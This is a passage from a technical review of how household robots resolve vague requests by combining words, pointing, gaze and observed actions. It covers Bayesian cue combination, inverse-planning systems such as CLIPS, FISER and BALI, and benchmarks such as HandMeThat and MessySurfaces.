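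CAPE has no measure of depth. In a flat picture, a pointing line crosses everything in front of the target and behind it, and CAPE sometimes picks one of those objects. In *A Multimodal Depth-Aware Method for Embodied Reference Understanding* (2025), Eyiokur, Yaman and colleagues added an estimated distance for each part of the picture. Depth alone did not help, scoring 70.8 against 71.2 for the plain network. The score improved when they combined the depth model with a second model, trained on reworded sentences, and added a rule for choosing between their answers. If the two models' boxes nearly coincide, the program uses the second model's box. Otherwise, it picks the candidate closest to the line from eye to fingertip. On the ISL pointing dataset, 190 videos that the program had not trained on, it scored 62.7 at the same threshold, compared with 47.7 for the Touch-Line Transformer.

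A robot that has to fetch the mug needs to know where the mug is in the room as well as in the picture. *GVT3D* (Shah, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) uses point clouds, which are sets of points in space that a depth camera or laser scanner records. Its model learns the pointing direction from the positions of the shoulders, elbows, wrists and index fingers, instead of using a line fixed in advance. It processes gesture, words and shapes together from an early stage.

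The model was tested on ImputeRefer, which has 35,000 examples in 707 scanned indoor scenes where computer-generated figures point at objects. The model's box had a three-dimensional overlap of at least 0.5 with the correct one in 66.7% of cases, against 58.7% for the previous best system, Ges3ViG. In scenes with several objects of the same kind, the model achieved 65.2% and Ges3ViG 55.8%.

Shah and colleagues also tested GVT3D with one source of information removed at a time. It found 59.3% of the targets when they replaced every description with "this one", and 29.0% when they removed the pointing figure. In this dataset the gesture helped more than the description, though the pointing figures probably point more consistently than residents do.

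Their trials with real people were much smaller. They fine-tuned the model on 80 samples from real people and tested it in 30 new scenes. Six judges accepted 70% of its boxes, compared with 56% of Ges3ViG's.

### Pointing seen from the speaker's own camera

These systems need an outside view of the speaker, which a household robot doesn't always have. *MIGU* (2026) notes that parts of the body the software needs to see may be partly or entirely outside the robot's field of view. For example, a robot handing over plates may see only an apron and one elbow. If the resident wears smart glasses, the glasses' camera can capture both her hand and the object from close to her own viewpoint.

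Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language*, collected 15,338 pictures from this viewpoint for the EgoPoint-Ground dataset. Some are real photographs and others are synthetic or edited. Nearly two thirds contain at least two objects of the same category. The program receives the picture, a box around the hand and a vague phrase such as "this object", and has to draw a box around the target. On the real photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B, a general VLM, drew a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 in 70.1% of cases, compared with 91.8% for people. Li, Liu and colleagues raised the model's score to 81.8% by having it reason in steps: estimate the direction of the finger, extend a ray, discard objects away from it, and check the rest against the words. The model can also answer that nothing fits, which is useful if the object is no longer there.

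A different benchmark, EgoPoint-Bench, tests whether models can answer questions about an object someone points at, such as what it is or whether it is edible. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced it with 10,567 simulated examples and 1,162 real ones. The best general model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 62.7% across the two test sets, compared with 95.9% for people and about 30% for random guessing. Training on the simulated pictures raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 60.5% to 78.3%. The gain was much smaller on real photographs (64.3% to 71.8%) than on simulated ones, which may be partly because simulated hands always aim along the finger, while people also aim by eye. The general models date from late 2025 and have successors, so the scores are better evidence of where the difficulty lies than of what the newest models can do.

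### Adding gaze

People often look at an object before they mention it, but they also look at things they don't want, so a robot that fetched everything they looked at would bring many wrong objects. *SemanticScanpath* (Menendez, Gienger and colleagues, 2025) therefore records which objects a person faces during each request and for how long, and adds this list to the transcript. A language model then uses both to decide which objects the person needs.

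In the tests, a person sat opposite the robot at a table with five objects and made three requests about breakfast, then three about a drink. The results table shows the percentage of cases in which the language model named the right objects when given only the transcript and a list of the objects, and when also given the gaze history.

| Request | Object meant | Words and objects | With gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
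| "Can you help me with this?" | Cereal box and bowl | 0.0 | 91.6 |
| "Could you pass me that bottle?" (for cereal) | Milk | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| "Can I also have some sugar?" | Small bowl | 0.0 | 56.3 |
| "I'm thirsty, can I have a drink?" | Cola, not Cola Zero | 8.8 | 85.7 |
| "Could you use this glass?" | Red glass | 18.1 | 100.0 |
| "I'd like to have some ice cubes with it" | Bowl | 5.2 | 76.7 |

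The robot can infer a lot from the words of the milk request, since milk is the obvious bottle to want with cereal. Sugar was harder because the robot saw only a bowl and had to work out what was inside. Without data on how long people looked, accuracy on the ice cubes fell from 76.7% to 51.0%, whereas shuffling the order of the glances made almost no difference.

The experimental conditions were easier than those in a kitchen would be. Seven coworkers took part, and Menendez and colleagues recombined their recordings into 343 dialogues per scenario, so each percentage is based on seven recordings of that request. The camera measured head direction rather than eye direction, and participants practised by facing objects as if pointing with their noses. If the recorded gaze missed the target, the experimenters had the person repeat the request, so the percentages exclude cases in which the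 gaze history didn't include the target.

### Combining the cues by Bayes' rule

Menendez and colleagues let the language model weigh words against gaze. A designer who wants to see the weights can instead use Bayes' rule, as the RSA model's pragmatic listener does for words. Each extra cue multiplies an object's probability by a likelihood, which is how probable that cue would be if the person wanted that object. The probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1.

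Suppose the resident says "the mug" and points. One mug lies on the estimated pointing line, a second mug is 10 degrees away from it and a bowl is 25 degrees away. Before the request, the resident is equally likely to mean any of the three. The designer assumes that pointing errors follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation σ of 10 degrees, so an object θ degrees off the line has a likelihood proportional to exp(−θ²/2σ²). The word "mug" fits both mugs equally well, and the bowl gets a likelihood of 0.10 for that word because people misname things and cameras misidentify them.

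| | First mug | Second mug | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees off the line | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Likelihood of the pointing | 1 | 0.607 | 0.044 |
| Likelihood of "the mug" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Probability after words and pointing | 0.619 | 0.375 | 0.006 |
| Likelihood of the gaze | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Probability after gaze as well | 0.320 | 0.679 | 0.002 |

The words nearly eliminate the bowl, and the pointing favours the first mug by only about 1.6 to 1. The gaze then makes the second mug more likely than the first, because the resident looked mostly at the second. If the designer could justify a σ of 5 degrees, the first mug would reach a probability of 0.88 before the gaze is included.

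The multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent given the object she wants, meaning that an error in one doesn't help predict the error in the other. Gaze and pointing aren't independent in this way, because the hand usually goes where the eyes have been looking. If the robot uses the line from eye to fingertip as the pointing direction, a mistake about her head position can also shift both cues the same way. Treating them as independent counts part of the same evidence twice.

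The effect is clearest when the cues agree. If she had looked mostly at the first mug (0.7, with 0.2 for the second and 0.1 for the bowl), the multiplication would raise that mug's probability from 0.62 to 0.85. But if she aimed her finger by looking, much of that increase is unjustified.

If two Gaussian cues have errors of equal size with correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the designer can correct for the correlation by raising both likelihoods to the power 1/(1 + ρ) before multiplying them. With ρ = 0.8, the first mug's probability is 0.72 instead of 0.85. In the original example, where hand and eyes disagree, the second mug's probability drops from 0.68 to 0.60. These results are approximate because the gaze figures are not strictly Gaussian, but changes of this size can alter what a robot should do. In the block-building game of Bila and colleagues, where guessing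 was worthwhile only above a 75% chance of being right, the builder would guess at 0.85 and ask at 0.72.

### The speaker's position and what she used last

Besides interpreting the words and the gesture, the robot has to know who is speaking and where that person is. At a table for four, the person with an arm out may not be the one talking, and which cup "my cup" means depends on who says it. The speaker's position also determines what left and right mean. If the robot faces her, "the box to my right" and "the box to your left" can be the same box. In *Embodied Referring Expression Comprehension in Human-Robot Interaction*, Islam, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier datasets tied descriptions to one person's perspective. They recorded 66 people giving 13,990 such descriptions to a telepresence robot, using cameras on both the robot and the speaker, along with gaze and depth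 sensors.

The robot should also work out which objects the resident can see. Suppose a cereal box hides the second mug from her but not from the robot. She is unlikely to point at a mug she can't see, so the robot might multiply the second mug's probability by 0.05. This raises the first mug's probability from 0.62, its value after words and pointing, to 0.96. A question like "where's the mug?" instead suggests that she means one she can't see.

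Recent use works in a similar way. If she drank from the second mug ten minutes ago, the robot might judge that she is three times as likely to want it as either of the others, which would give it the highest probability, 0.64. The value of this cue depends on what she is doing, since a used mug is the wrong one if she is about to make tea for a visitor. The factors of 0.05 and 3 are guesses, and there is little data for estimating them. YouRefIt and ImputeRefer show a person referring to an object but don't record what anyone in the home used before.

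### Searching for an object out of view

Sometimes the object is outside the robot's view. A resident might point through a doorway and say "the red cup", and the robot has to go and look. LEGS-POMDP treats this search as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a way of planning when the robot can't directly observe the facts it needs. The robot keeps a probability for each place the object might be. At each step it can move, look around or declare that it has found the object. It receives a small penalty for every move or look and a reward for a correct declaration, so it stops searching when the expected benefit of another look is smaller than the penalty.

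After each observation, He and colleagues' method updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using one likelihood each for the camera image, the person's words and her pointing. It raises each likelihood to its own power, which sets how much that likelihood counts. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the cues are independent, and mention that pointing and words like "that" tend to go together. A designer could use the powers to discount correlated cues.

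In simulated grids of up to 20 by 20 cells with obstacles and distracting objects, the robot succeeded in 48% of trials without any instruction, 62% with pointing alone, 71% with words alone and 89% with both.

Misleading input was worse than none because it made the robot search confidently in the wrong place instead of considering every option. Success fell to 17% when the gesture was wrong, 9% when the words were wrong and 2% when the two conflicted.

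The shape of the Gaussian curve may be part of the problem. With a σ of 10 degrees, an object 40 degrees off the line has a likelihood of 0.0003, so it would take a lot of later evidence to make that object a likely candidate again. The formula He and colleagues use for words never goes below a small minimum, even for an object that doesn't match. Giving pointing a similar minimum would allow for the robot having misread the arm.

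They also tried their system on a four-legged robot with an arm, in a space with three identical red cups. The robot stayed in place and looked ten times. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, fell by 61% with words and pointing together, 41% with pointing alone and 34% with words alone. They then showed the robot completing a search, but describe the real-world tests as limited. The success rates above come only from simulation.

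### How the failures show

Models repeatedly make two mistakes. The first is choosing whatever is next to the finger in the picture instead of following the finger's direction. Li, Gao and colleagues often found this mistake when they examined 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. In one case, a person pointed at a white jacket, but perspective put the fingertip closer to a brown one, and both models answered about the brown one.

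A robot that follows the pointing ray exactly can still choose the wrong object. Shah and colleagues report that in crowded scenes the object nearest the ray is often not the target, because the words describe something else nearby. When they sped up GVT3D by having it examine only the few objects closest to the ray in detail, it sometimes discarded the right one before considering the description. If a resident points at a crowded draining board and says "the small pan", the robot needs to keep several candidates until it has used both the gesture and the words.

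The second mistake, also common among the 400, is to ignore the gesture and answer about a prominent or distant object. *PointVG-R* (2026) reports that general models default to the dominant category in the scene, and *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (2026) found that they favour prominent or central objects. They also mixed up the order when someone pointed at several things in turn, which would cause errors with an instruction like "put this in there".

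Prompt wording can strongly affect how a model uses a gesture. In *Beyond Object Categories*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the model Qwen-VL pictures from YouRefIt with sentences about the person's needs, such as "I would like to dry my body" for a towel. At an IoU threshold of 0.25, it scored 48.5 with the stated intention alone, 35.4 when told only to look where the person was pointing, and 53.2 with both. When they added a sentence about the person's situation, it scored 54.4 with the pointing mentioned last and 36.6 with it mentioned first. The pictures, gestures and needs were the same, so an engineer who tests only one prompt could easily misjudge how well a model uses pointing.

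The second mistake, ignoring the gesture, is easy to miss at home. When a resident points and says "the mug" and there is only one mug, the robot chooses correctly whether or not it uses the gesture. The mistake shows when a second mug stands half hidden behind the kettle and she is pointing at that one. A robot can check for this by measuring the angle between its chosen object and the pointing line, and looking again if the angle is much larger than its usual error. An evaluator can keep the sentence and the room the same and have the person point at the other mug. If the robot still brings the first one, it isn't using the gesture.

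## Inferring the goal from what the person is doing

A resident carries three plates to the table and then says to her robot, "Could you get the forks and knives?" without pointing or saying how many. Most housemates would look at the plates and bring three of each. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) used this scene in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* to test CLIPS, a program that infers a person's goal from their actions and words together. It does this through inverse planning, which means working out which goal would make the person's observed actions sensible.

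### Planning in reverse

An ordinary planner starts from a goal and works out actions that achieve it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and uses Bayes' rule to compare the goals that might lie behind them:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal, plan)

Here P(goal) is the prior probability of each goal. P(actions | goal) is the chance that someone with that goal would act as she did. P(words | goal, plan) is the chance that she would say what she said, given the goal and the plan she has in mind for herself and the robot.

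To calculate P(actions | goal), the designer assumes that people are roughly efficient. In CLIPS, the chance that she takes action *a* is proportional to exp(−β*Q*), where *Q* is the estimated cost of reaching her goal if she starts with *a*. β sets how consistently she picks the action with the lowest *Q*, much as α does for words in the RSA model.

Suppose the robot thinks a woman is equally likely to be laying the table for two, three or four people. She has put down two plates and could go next for a third plate or for the cutlery. If she is laying for three or four, both choices are equally efficient, so she fetches the plate half the time. If she is laying for two, fetching a third plate and returning it would add perhaps 4 steps. With β = 1, she would then fetch it with probability e⁻⁴/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.018.

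To model her words, suppose she mentions a random selection of the kinds of item still missing. If she is laying for two or three, only forks and knives are missing. She could ask for the forks, the knives or both, so she asks for both a third of the time. If she is laying for four, a plate is missing too. That makes seven possible selections, so she asks for just the forks and knives a seventh of the time.

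| | For two | For three | For four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of fetching the third plate | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of asking for just forks and knives | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| Probability after the third plate | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Probability after the words as well | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

The third plate makes two people very unlikely, but the table could still be for three or four. The request makes three more likely, because someone laying the table for four would often have mentioned the missing plate.

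These figures depend on how efficient the robot assumes she is. With β = 0.25, someone setting the table for two would fetch an unneeded plate 27% of the time, so the probability of three people falls to 0.51 and that of two rises to 0.27. CLIPS places a prior over 33 values of β between 1/8 and 32 and updates it after each action, so it draws weaker conclusions from someone who wanders about.

### From watching to helping

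The method grew out of a program that inferred goals without taking part in the task. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 20 short animations of a person and a robot working together in a grid of locked doors, keys and gems, similar to the one Saad and colleagues later used. The program treats the pair as a single agent with one plan and infers which gem they are after. Its inferences closely matched those of human onlookers, with a correlation of 0.96. Both the program and the people identified the right goal sooner when they had the person's instruction as well as the actions.

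A robot that is part of the pair cannot reuse this calculation unchanged, because the onlooker treats the robot's actions as evidence as well as the person's. If the robot had stood still so far, it would conclude that the person must want something that needs no help. CLIPS therefore takes the robot's actions as given and infers the goal only from the person's.

The program goes through five steps:

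1. It lists the possible goals and gives each the same prior probability.
2. For each goal, it searches for an efficient joint plan for the person and the robot, starting from the current situation.
3. It estimates how likely the person's words are under each plan. It picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as fetching an object or unlocking a door, and combines up to three or four of them into possible commands. A language model then gives the probability that someone would express each command in exactly the words the person used.
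4. It multiplies these probabilities with those of the person's actions to get a posterior over the goals.
5. It picks the robot action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals according to their probabilities.

For step 3, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose older language models without instruction tuning, because tuned models tend to assign too much probability to a single wording.

Step 5 lets the robot help before it is sure of the goal. In the table-laying example, suppose the penalty is one point for each missing place setting, because someone has to fetch it later, and two for each surplus one. Bringing three settings has an expected penalty of 0.34, compared with 1.27 for two and 1.46 for four. In one test problem, the person asks for a red door to be unlocked, but there are two red doors. CLIPS picks the door that leads to two of the gems she may want, rather than the door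 that leads to only one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the program on 30 problems in the grid and 25 in VirtualHome, a simulated household where the goals were chores such as setting the table or preparing a stew. They compared it with versions that used only the words or only the actions, and with a literal follower that ignored what the person had been doing. For the grid, they also tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model for images and text, and 100 people. In the table, "right help" is precision, the share of the chosen ways of helping that were among the best.

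| | Probability given to true goal (grid) | Right help (grid) | Probability given to true goal (home) | Right help (home) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Literal follower | – | 0.65 | – | 0.64 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | – |

A uniform guess over the four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so GPT-4V and the actions-only version did little better than chance in the grid. The literal follower's plans in the simulated home were 48% longer than those of CLIPS. The literal follower also failed when the person asked for one red key but needed two, whereas CLIPS fetched both.

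The GPT-4V result is now mainly of historical interest, because the model received only the last frame of each animation, with no worked examples, and its successors are much stronger. The other comparisons show that words and actions together identified goals better than either did alone. But the researchers wrote the problems to include cases where words or actions alone would be ambiguous, and the true goal was always on CLIPS's list of possible goals, which had 4 entries in the grid and 6 to 12 in the home. CLIPS also cannot ask questions. Its rule for choosing actions assumes that the goal will become clear after the next step, so it leaves out the value of learning more about the goal.

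### HandMeThat's four levels

*HandMeThat*, a benchmark by Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, has a much larger range of goals. It contains 10,000 text episodes, each set in a home with 14 locations and usually more than 200 movable objects. Its templates, taken from the household activities in BEHAVIOR-100, can produce over 300,000 different goals. In each episode, a simulated person follows an optimal plan towards one of these goals, stops partway and asks the robot for something. A Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model of the speaker chooses the wording of the request.

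The episodes fall into four levels, based on what the robot needs to identify the right object. The examples below all take place in a kitchen where someone is slicing apples to put in a jar.

| Level | What identifies the object | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The words alone | "Bring me the knife in the sink", and there is only one knife in the sink |
| 2 | The words and her goal | "Hand me that one on the table", and the table holds a knife, a dry rag and a cooked burger |
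| 3 | The words, her goal and what she could have said instead | "Hand me that one on the table", and the table holds a knife and the only jar, while a second knife is in the sink |
| 4 | Nothing the robot has seen or heard | "Bring me that", and she needs both a knife and a jar |

The level 3 example is the same as the sofa puzzle from the RSA calculation, except that it takes place in a kitchen and the jar replaces the coat, so she probably means the knife.

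Even people find the harder levels difficult. Given a full description of the scene and a single attempt, they succeeded in 92% of episodes at level 1, 80% at level 2, 36% at level 3 and 16% at level 4. Level 4 is hard by design, because the robot is supposed to need more information. Some level 3 episodes are unintentionally impossible because the simulated speaker chooses her words as though the robot already knew her goal, when it has only seen a few of her actions. Working out what the robot could realistically infer would have taken too much computation. A real speaker can make the same mistake when she assumes that the robot saw her take the apples out.

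### Inferring the intention first

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, proposed a two-stage method called FISER. The first stage, social reasoning, turns the ambiguous request into a definite task, such as "give her the knife on the table". The second, embodied reasoning, works out the robot's movements for that task. An optional stage before these two infers which part of their own plan the person needs help with.

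FISER has two implementations. One is a small network of about five million parameters, trained from scratch on HandMeThat episodes. The other is a set of prompts that takes GPT-4 Turbo through the same stages. The table gives the percentage of episodes each completed on the second version of the benchmark when given a full description of the scene.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
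| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | 72 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, FISER prompts | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| Trained network, no separate stages | 77.7 | 55.3 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| Trained network, FISER | 89.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Trained network, FISER and her plan | 72.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 51.0 |

Separating the stages helped the trained network at every level. Adding the inference about her plan helped only at level 4 and worsened results at level 1, where the words are already enough. The two stages also worked better when the researchers trained them separately than as one network.

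The trained network also beat people at levels 3 and 4, though it is unlikely to understand people better than the human players do. Every episode came from the same generator, so the network could learn which requests the simulated person tends to make, while the human players had only common sense to go on. That knowledge is specific to the simulator, so a robot in a real home would need to learn what its own residents tend to ask for. Training labels would also be hard to get, because the simulator records the person's true intention at every request and a real home has no such record.

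Wan, Wu and colleagues examined GPT-4 Turbo's failures at level 2 and attributed 36% to planning errors (such as invalid actions or objects that did not exist), 31% to inferring the wrong intention, and 23% to bringing the person something that was already where it belonged. The model did much better when the researchers removed most of the irrelevant objects from the description. A poor score on this benchmark can therefore mean that the model lost track of a list of 200 objects.

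### Pictures made from the text

*CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether pictures of the scene help a model that struggles with a long text. For every action in an episode, the CEMIR system uses one model to write a short description of the scene and another to turn that description into an image. The model under test receives the original text, the descriptions and the images. The paper compares CEMIR with FISER's prompts on 400 HandMeThat episodes, 100 per level, using four models from the small Qwen2.5-Omni-3B up to GPT-5, and runs every episode three times.

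| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, FISER | 81.3 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5, CEMIR | 83.0 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| All four models, FISER | 60.9 | 11.6 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| All four models, CEMIR | 59.6 | 13.2 | 5.4 | 5.9 |

None of the 16 comparisons, one for each model at each level, showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The closest to significance was GPT-5 Mini at level 3, where CEMIR did three points worse, but chance alone would produce about one such result in 16. These results don't prove that the two methods are equal, but they limit how much the pictures could be helping. For GPT-5 across all levels, the 95% confidence interval for CEMIR's advantage runs from −1.25 to 2.25 points. At single levels the intervals are wider, up to about five points either way.

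The result makes sense because the episode text already lists every object and its state. CEMIR makes its pictures from that text alone, so they cannot add evidence about what the person wants, a principle known in information theory as the data processing inequality. A picture could still present the same facts in a form that a model uses more easily, and earlier studies had found small gains of this kind on text classification and question answering. It could also introduce mistakes. Two people checked a sample of 498 steps and found that the generated material matched the episode in 94% of them.

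Hosseynzadeh and colleagues limit their conclusion to generated material. A camera in a real kitchen records information that nobody has written down, as did the gaze tracking that Menendez and colleagues added to transcripts of spoken requests.

GPT-5's success rate at level 2 was 18%, and GPT-4 Turbo's was 36% with FISER's prompts. The two studies used different samples of episodes and different worked examples, so this gap does not mean that the newer model is worse at inferring goals. In both studies, success fell steeply from level 1, where the instruction is enough, to level 2, where the model has to work out what the person is doing.

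### When nobody can list the goals

CLIPS needs a list of goals before it starts, and no such list could cover everything people do in a kitchen. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, which uses a language model to propose goals during the task. A person might say "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and start fetching oats and fruit. The model suggests fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait, scores how well each fits what the person has said and done, and revises the list after every action.

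To choose its next action, the robot considers possible sequences of human and robot actions a few steps ahead. A language model rates how well each action serves each likely goal and each preference the person has stated, and the robot begins the sequence with the highest total score. Fetching a bowl would score well here because both breakfasts need one.

BALI can also ask a question when it is uncertain. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its beliefs, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each goal. Entropy is zero when one goal is certain and reaches its maximum, log *n*, when all *n* goals are equally likely. The robot asks when

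*H* > *C*(*t*) × log *n*

where *C*(*t*) is the cost of interrupting. The cost is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking several in a row. In the table-laying example, the final probabilities of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.29 have an entropy of 0.71, and log 3 is 1.10. The robot would ask how many people are coming only if *C*(*t*) were below 0.65.

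When the robot decides to ask a question, it picks the one with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which its possible answers would reduce the entropy. Asking "Warm or chilled?" would distinguish oatmeal from a parfait, but the robot would learn nothing new by asking "Is it for breakfast?"

Ghose and colleagues say that BALI asks only when the expected information gain exceeds the cost of interrupting, but their formula compares that cost with the current entropy. Under this formula, a very unsure robot would interrupt even when no available question would resolve its uncertainty, or when the likely goals all call for the same next step.

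The tests of BALI covered 967 simulated cooking sessions in which the person made one of 30 recipes, averaging 23 steps, that the robot did not know in advance. When the robot could not ask questions, its best guess at the dish was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 56.7% for GOOD, an earlier method that infers goals from dialogue alone. BALI still added far fewer needless steps per session (4.9, against 13.4 for GOOD and 11.8 for a version that used only the person's actions). The right dish was among its top three guesses 98% of the time, so it could often pick an action that suited several of them. Allowing questions raised its accuracy to 75.2% and cut the needless steps to 4.1. With a larger language model, the figures were 78.9% and 3.1, and the robot asked about two questions per session.

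The simulated cooks made no mistakes, never changed their minds, and took strict turns with the robot. The trials with a physical robot arm were only a demonstration with three members of the research group, who said their actions aloud so that the robot did not have to recognise them. When one asked for "something quick" and started a smoothie, the robot began blending before all the ingredients were in. Each step took 12 to 14 seconds of computation.

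### Misheard words and unstated conditions

An inferred goal can also help a robot recover words it misheard. SIFToM (Spoken Instruction Following through Theory of Mind) uses the situation and the person's likely goal to interpret speech garbled by noise or mispronunciation. Suppose the speech recogniser gives a probability of 0.6 to "corks" and 0.4 to "forks". If a person laying the table is 30 times as likely to ask for forks as for corks, the odds become 30 × 0.4/0.6, or 20 to 1 in favour of forks.

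The same arithmetic can override what she said. If the recording is clear and favours "corks" by 20 to 1, the inferred goal's factor of 30 in favour of forks still outweighs it. The robot then brings forks, though she may want corks for a child's school project. The factor of 30 came from the designer's model of what people say while they lay tables, and that model leaves out people who do two things at once. A robot can guard against this error by limiting how much the inferred goal counts against clear speech.

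A robot that hasn't watched anyone can still infer goals from a remark and the state of the home. In an example from *TASKGROUND* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a grandmother says that the storm is getting worse, rain is coming into the office and her grandson is about to call. She asks the robot to get her cup and the small table ready in there. The cup and the table are dirty and the office window is open. She needs the robot to close the window, clean both things and put the cup on the table, but she mentions neither the window nor the cleaning.

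TaskGround is a method for such requests. A language model first picks the relevant items from an inventory of the whole home, then turns the request into an ordered list of conditions, such as "window closed" and "table clean". Handwritten household rules add any steps the model missed, such as closing the dishwasher before starting it, and an ordinary program converts the conditions into actions.

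FullHome is a set of 400 simulated tasks. On the tasks set in VirtualHome, GPT-5 produced a correct final state 45.5% of the time when it received the full scene and planned directly, and 73.5% of the time with TaskGround. Where the order of the steps also counted, its success rate rose from 26% to 46%. Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run in the home, went from 0% to 47.5% on final states.

When the small model had to produce actions straight from a trimmed description of the scene, it covered 86.5% of the relevant objects but only 43.8% of the conditions the person wanted. Writing the conditions down first raised coverage of the conditions to 79.3%, a gain similar to the one FISER got from stating the intention before planning.

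FullHome's scoring does not test for overconfident guessing. A task counts as a success if every required condition holds at the end, regardless of what else the robot changed. A robot that closed the window and cleaned the table would pass even if it threw away the papers it found there.

### Where the assumptions fail at home

Inverse planning with a fixed list of goals has trouble when the true goal isn't on the list. Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals, so their probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose the resident is taking her plates to the table to pack them for a move, and she wraps one in newspaper. Someone laying the table for two, three or four would be very unlikely to do that. But if it is equally unlikely in all three cases, the goals' relative probabilities don't change, and the robot still assigns a 68% probability to her laying the table for three.

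A designer can deal with this by adding a "something else" hypothesis that gives any action a modest probability. Suppose that hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.05 and gives the wrapping a probability of 0.05, while the listed goals give it 0.001. After the first wrapped plate, the probability of "something else" rises to 0.72. The robot still can't identify her goal, but it has a reason to stop fetching forks. Having a language model propose goals, as BALI does, is more flexible, but the model can still leave out the right one.

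Actions done from habit can look like evidence of a goal too. Suppose a resident fills the kettle on most mornings whether or not she wants tea. A robot that assumes every action serves a purpose might put the chance of her filling it at 0.9 if she wants tea and 0.1 if she doesn't. Starting from even odds, it would be 90% sure that she wants tea when she fills the kettle. If she fills it out of habit on 80% of mornings and acts as the robot expects on the rest, the chances are 0.98 and 0.82, and the robot should be only 54% sure. It can learn how often she acts from habit only by keeping track of the mornings when she filled the kettle and made no tea. In HandMeThat every action belongs to an optimal plan, so a robot can do well there without any practice at ignoring habits.

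People are also often inefficient. They forget what they came for, walk back for a spoon or get distracted by the phone. Learning β, as CLIPS does, lets the robot account for a resident who is always a little disorganised. It works less well when someone is efficient for ten minutes and then muddled for one, because a single β has to fit both periods.

An interruption can also change the person's goal, but CLIPS, FISER and BALI all assume that the goal stays the same throughout. Suppose the robot assigns a 99% probability to the resident making dinner and 1% to her packing a lunchbox, and her next action is 20 times as likely if she is packing a lunchbox. Under the fixed-goal assumption, the probability of the lunchbox rises only to 0.17. If the robot instead allows a 10% chance before each action that she has started afresh, with either goal equally likely, it rises to 0.56. The drawback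 is that the robot is always a little less sure about dinner, even on evenings when nothing interrupts her.

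## Telling rubbish from things that matter when asked to clean up

A robot that knows the resident wants the table clear for dinner must still work out which things on it are rubbish. Its software may easily recognise a carton, a stack of papers and a toy car, but it also needs to know whether the carton is empty, whether anyone still needs the papers and whether the car is on display. It can look for evidence by examining the objects more closely and by considering how people have arranged and treated them.

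### Questions and close-ups

*Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) begins with a robot that has to tidy a desk with a detailed Lego sports car on it. Most people would leave the car alone, though they might put away a few bricks that a toddler had stuck together. A language model can draw this distinction too, but only if it knows which of the two is on the desk, and a bag may be hiding half of the object from the camera.

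Their method divides the work between a language model, GPT-4, and an early VLM called InstructBLIP:

1. The software gives the language model a list of the objects on the surface.
2. For each object, the language model writes down what the right way to tidy it would depend on, and turns that into a yes-or-no question. A half-eaten apple belongs in the bin and a whole one does not, so it asks whether someone has started eating the apple. For a charging cable, it asks whether the cable is connected to a device.
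3. The language model chooses the angle for a close-up: front, back, left, right or top. To see what an opaque mug contains, it chooses the top.
4. The VLM answers the question from the close-up with "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the software adds the answer to the language model's notes.
5. After as many as five rounds of questions, the language model picks the best way to tidy the object from a list of options.

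The prompt limits the language model to questions a photograph can answer, and specifically excludes asking whether anyone is using the object. That is the most useful question about the half-full mug from the resident's table, but a close-up can show that there is coffee in the mug, not whether somebody is coming back to drink it.

Similarly, in one of the prompt's worked examples, the question about a stack of papers is whether it is straight. The answer helps a robot decide whether to neaten the stack, but it gives little direct evidence of whether the household still needs the papers.

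### What MessySurfaces measured

To test the method, Kwon and colleagues made MessySurfaces, a set of photographs of 308 objects on 70 real surfaces. Fifty-one people took the pictures. For each surface, they chose four to six objects and photographed the whole scene, then each object from the five angles. Forty-five of the surfaces are office desks, and only 12 are kitchen counters or dining tables.

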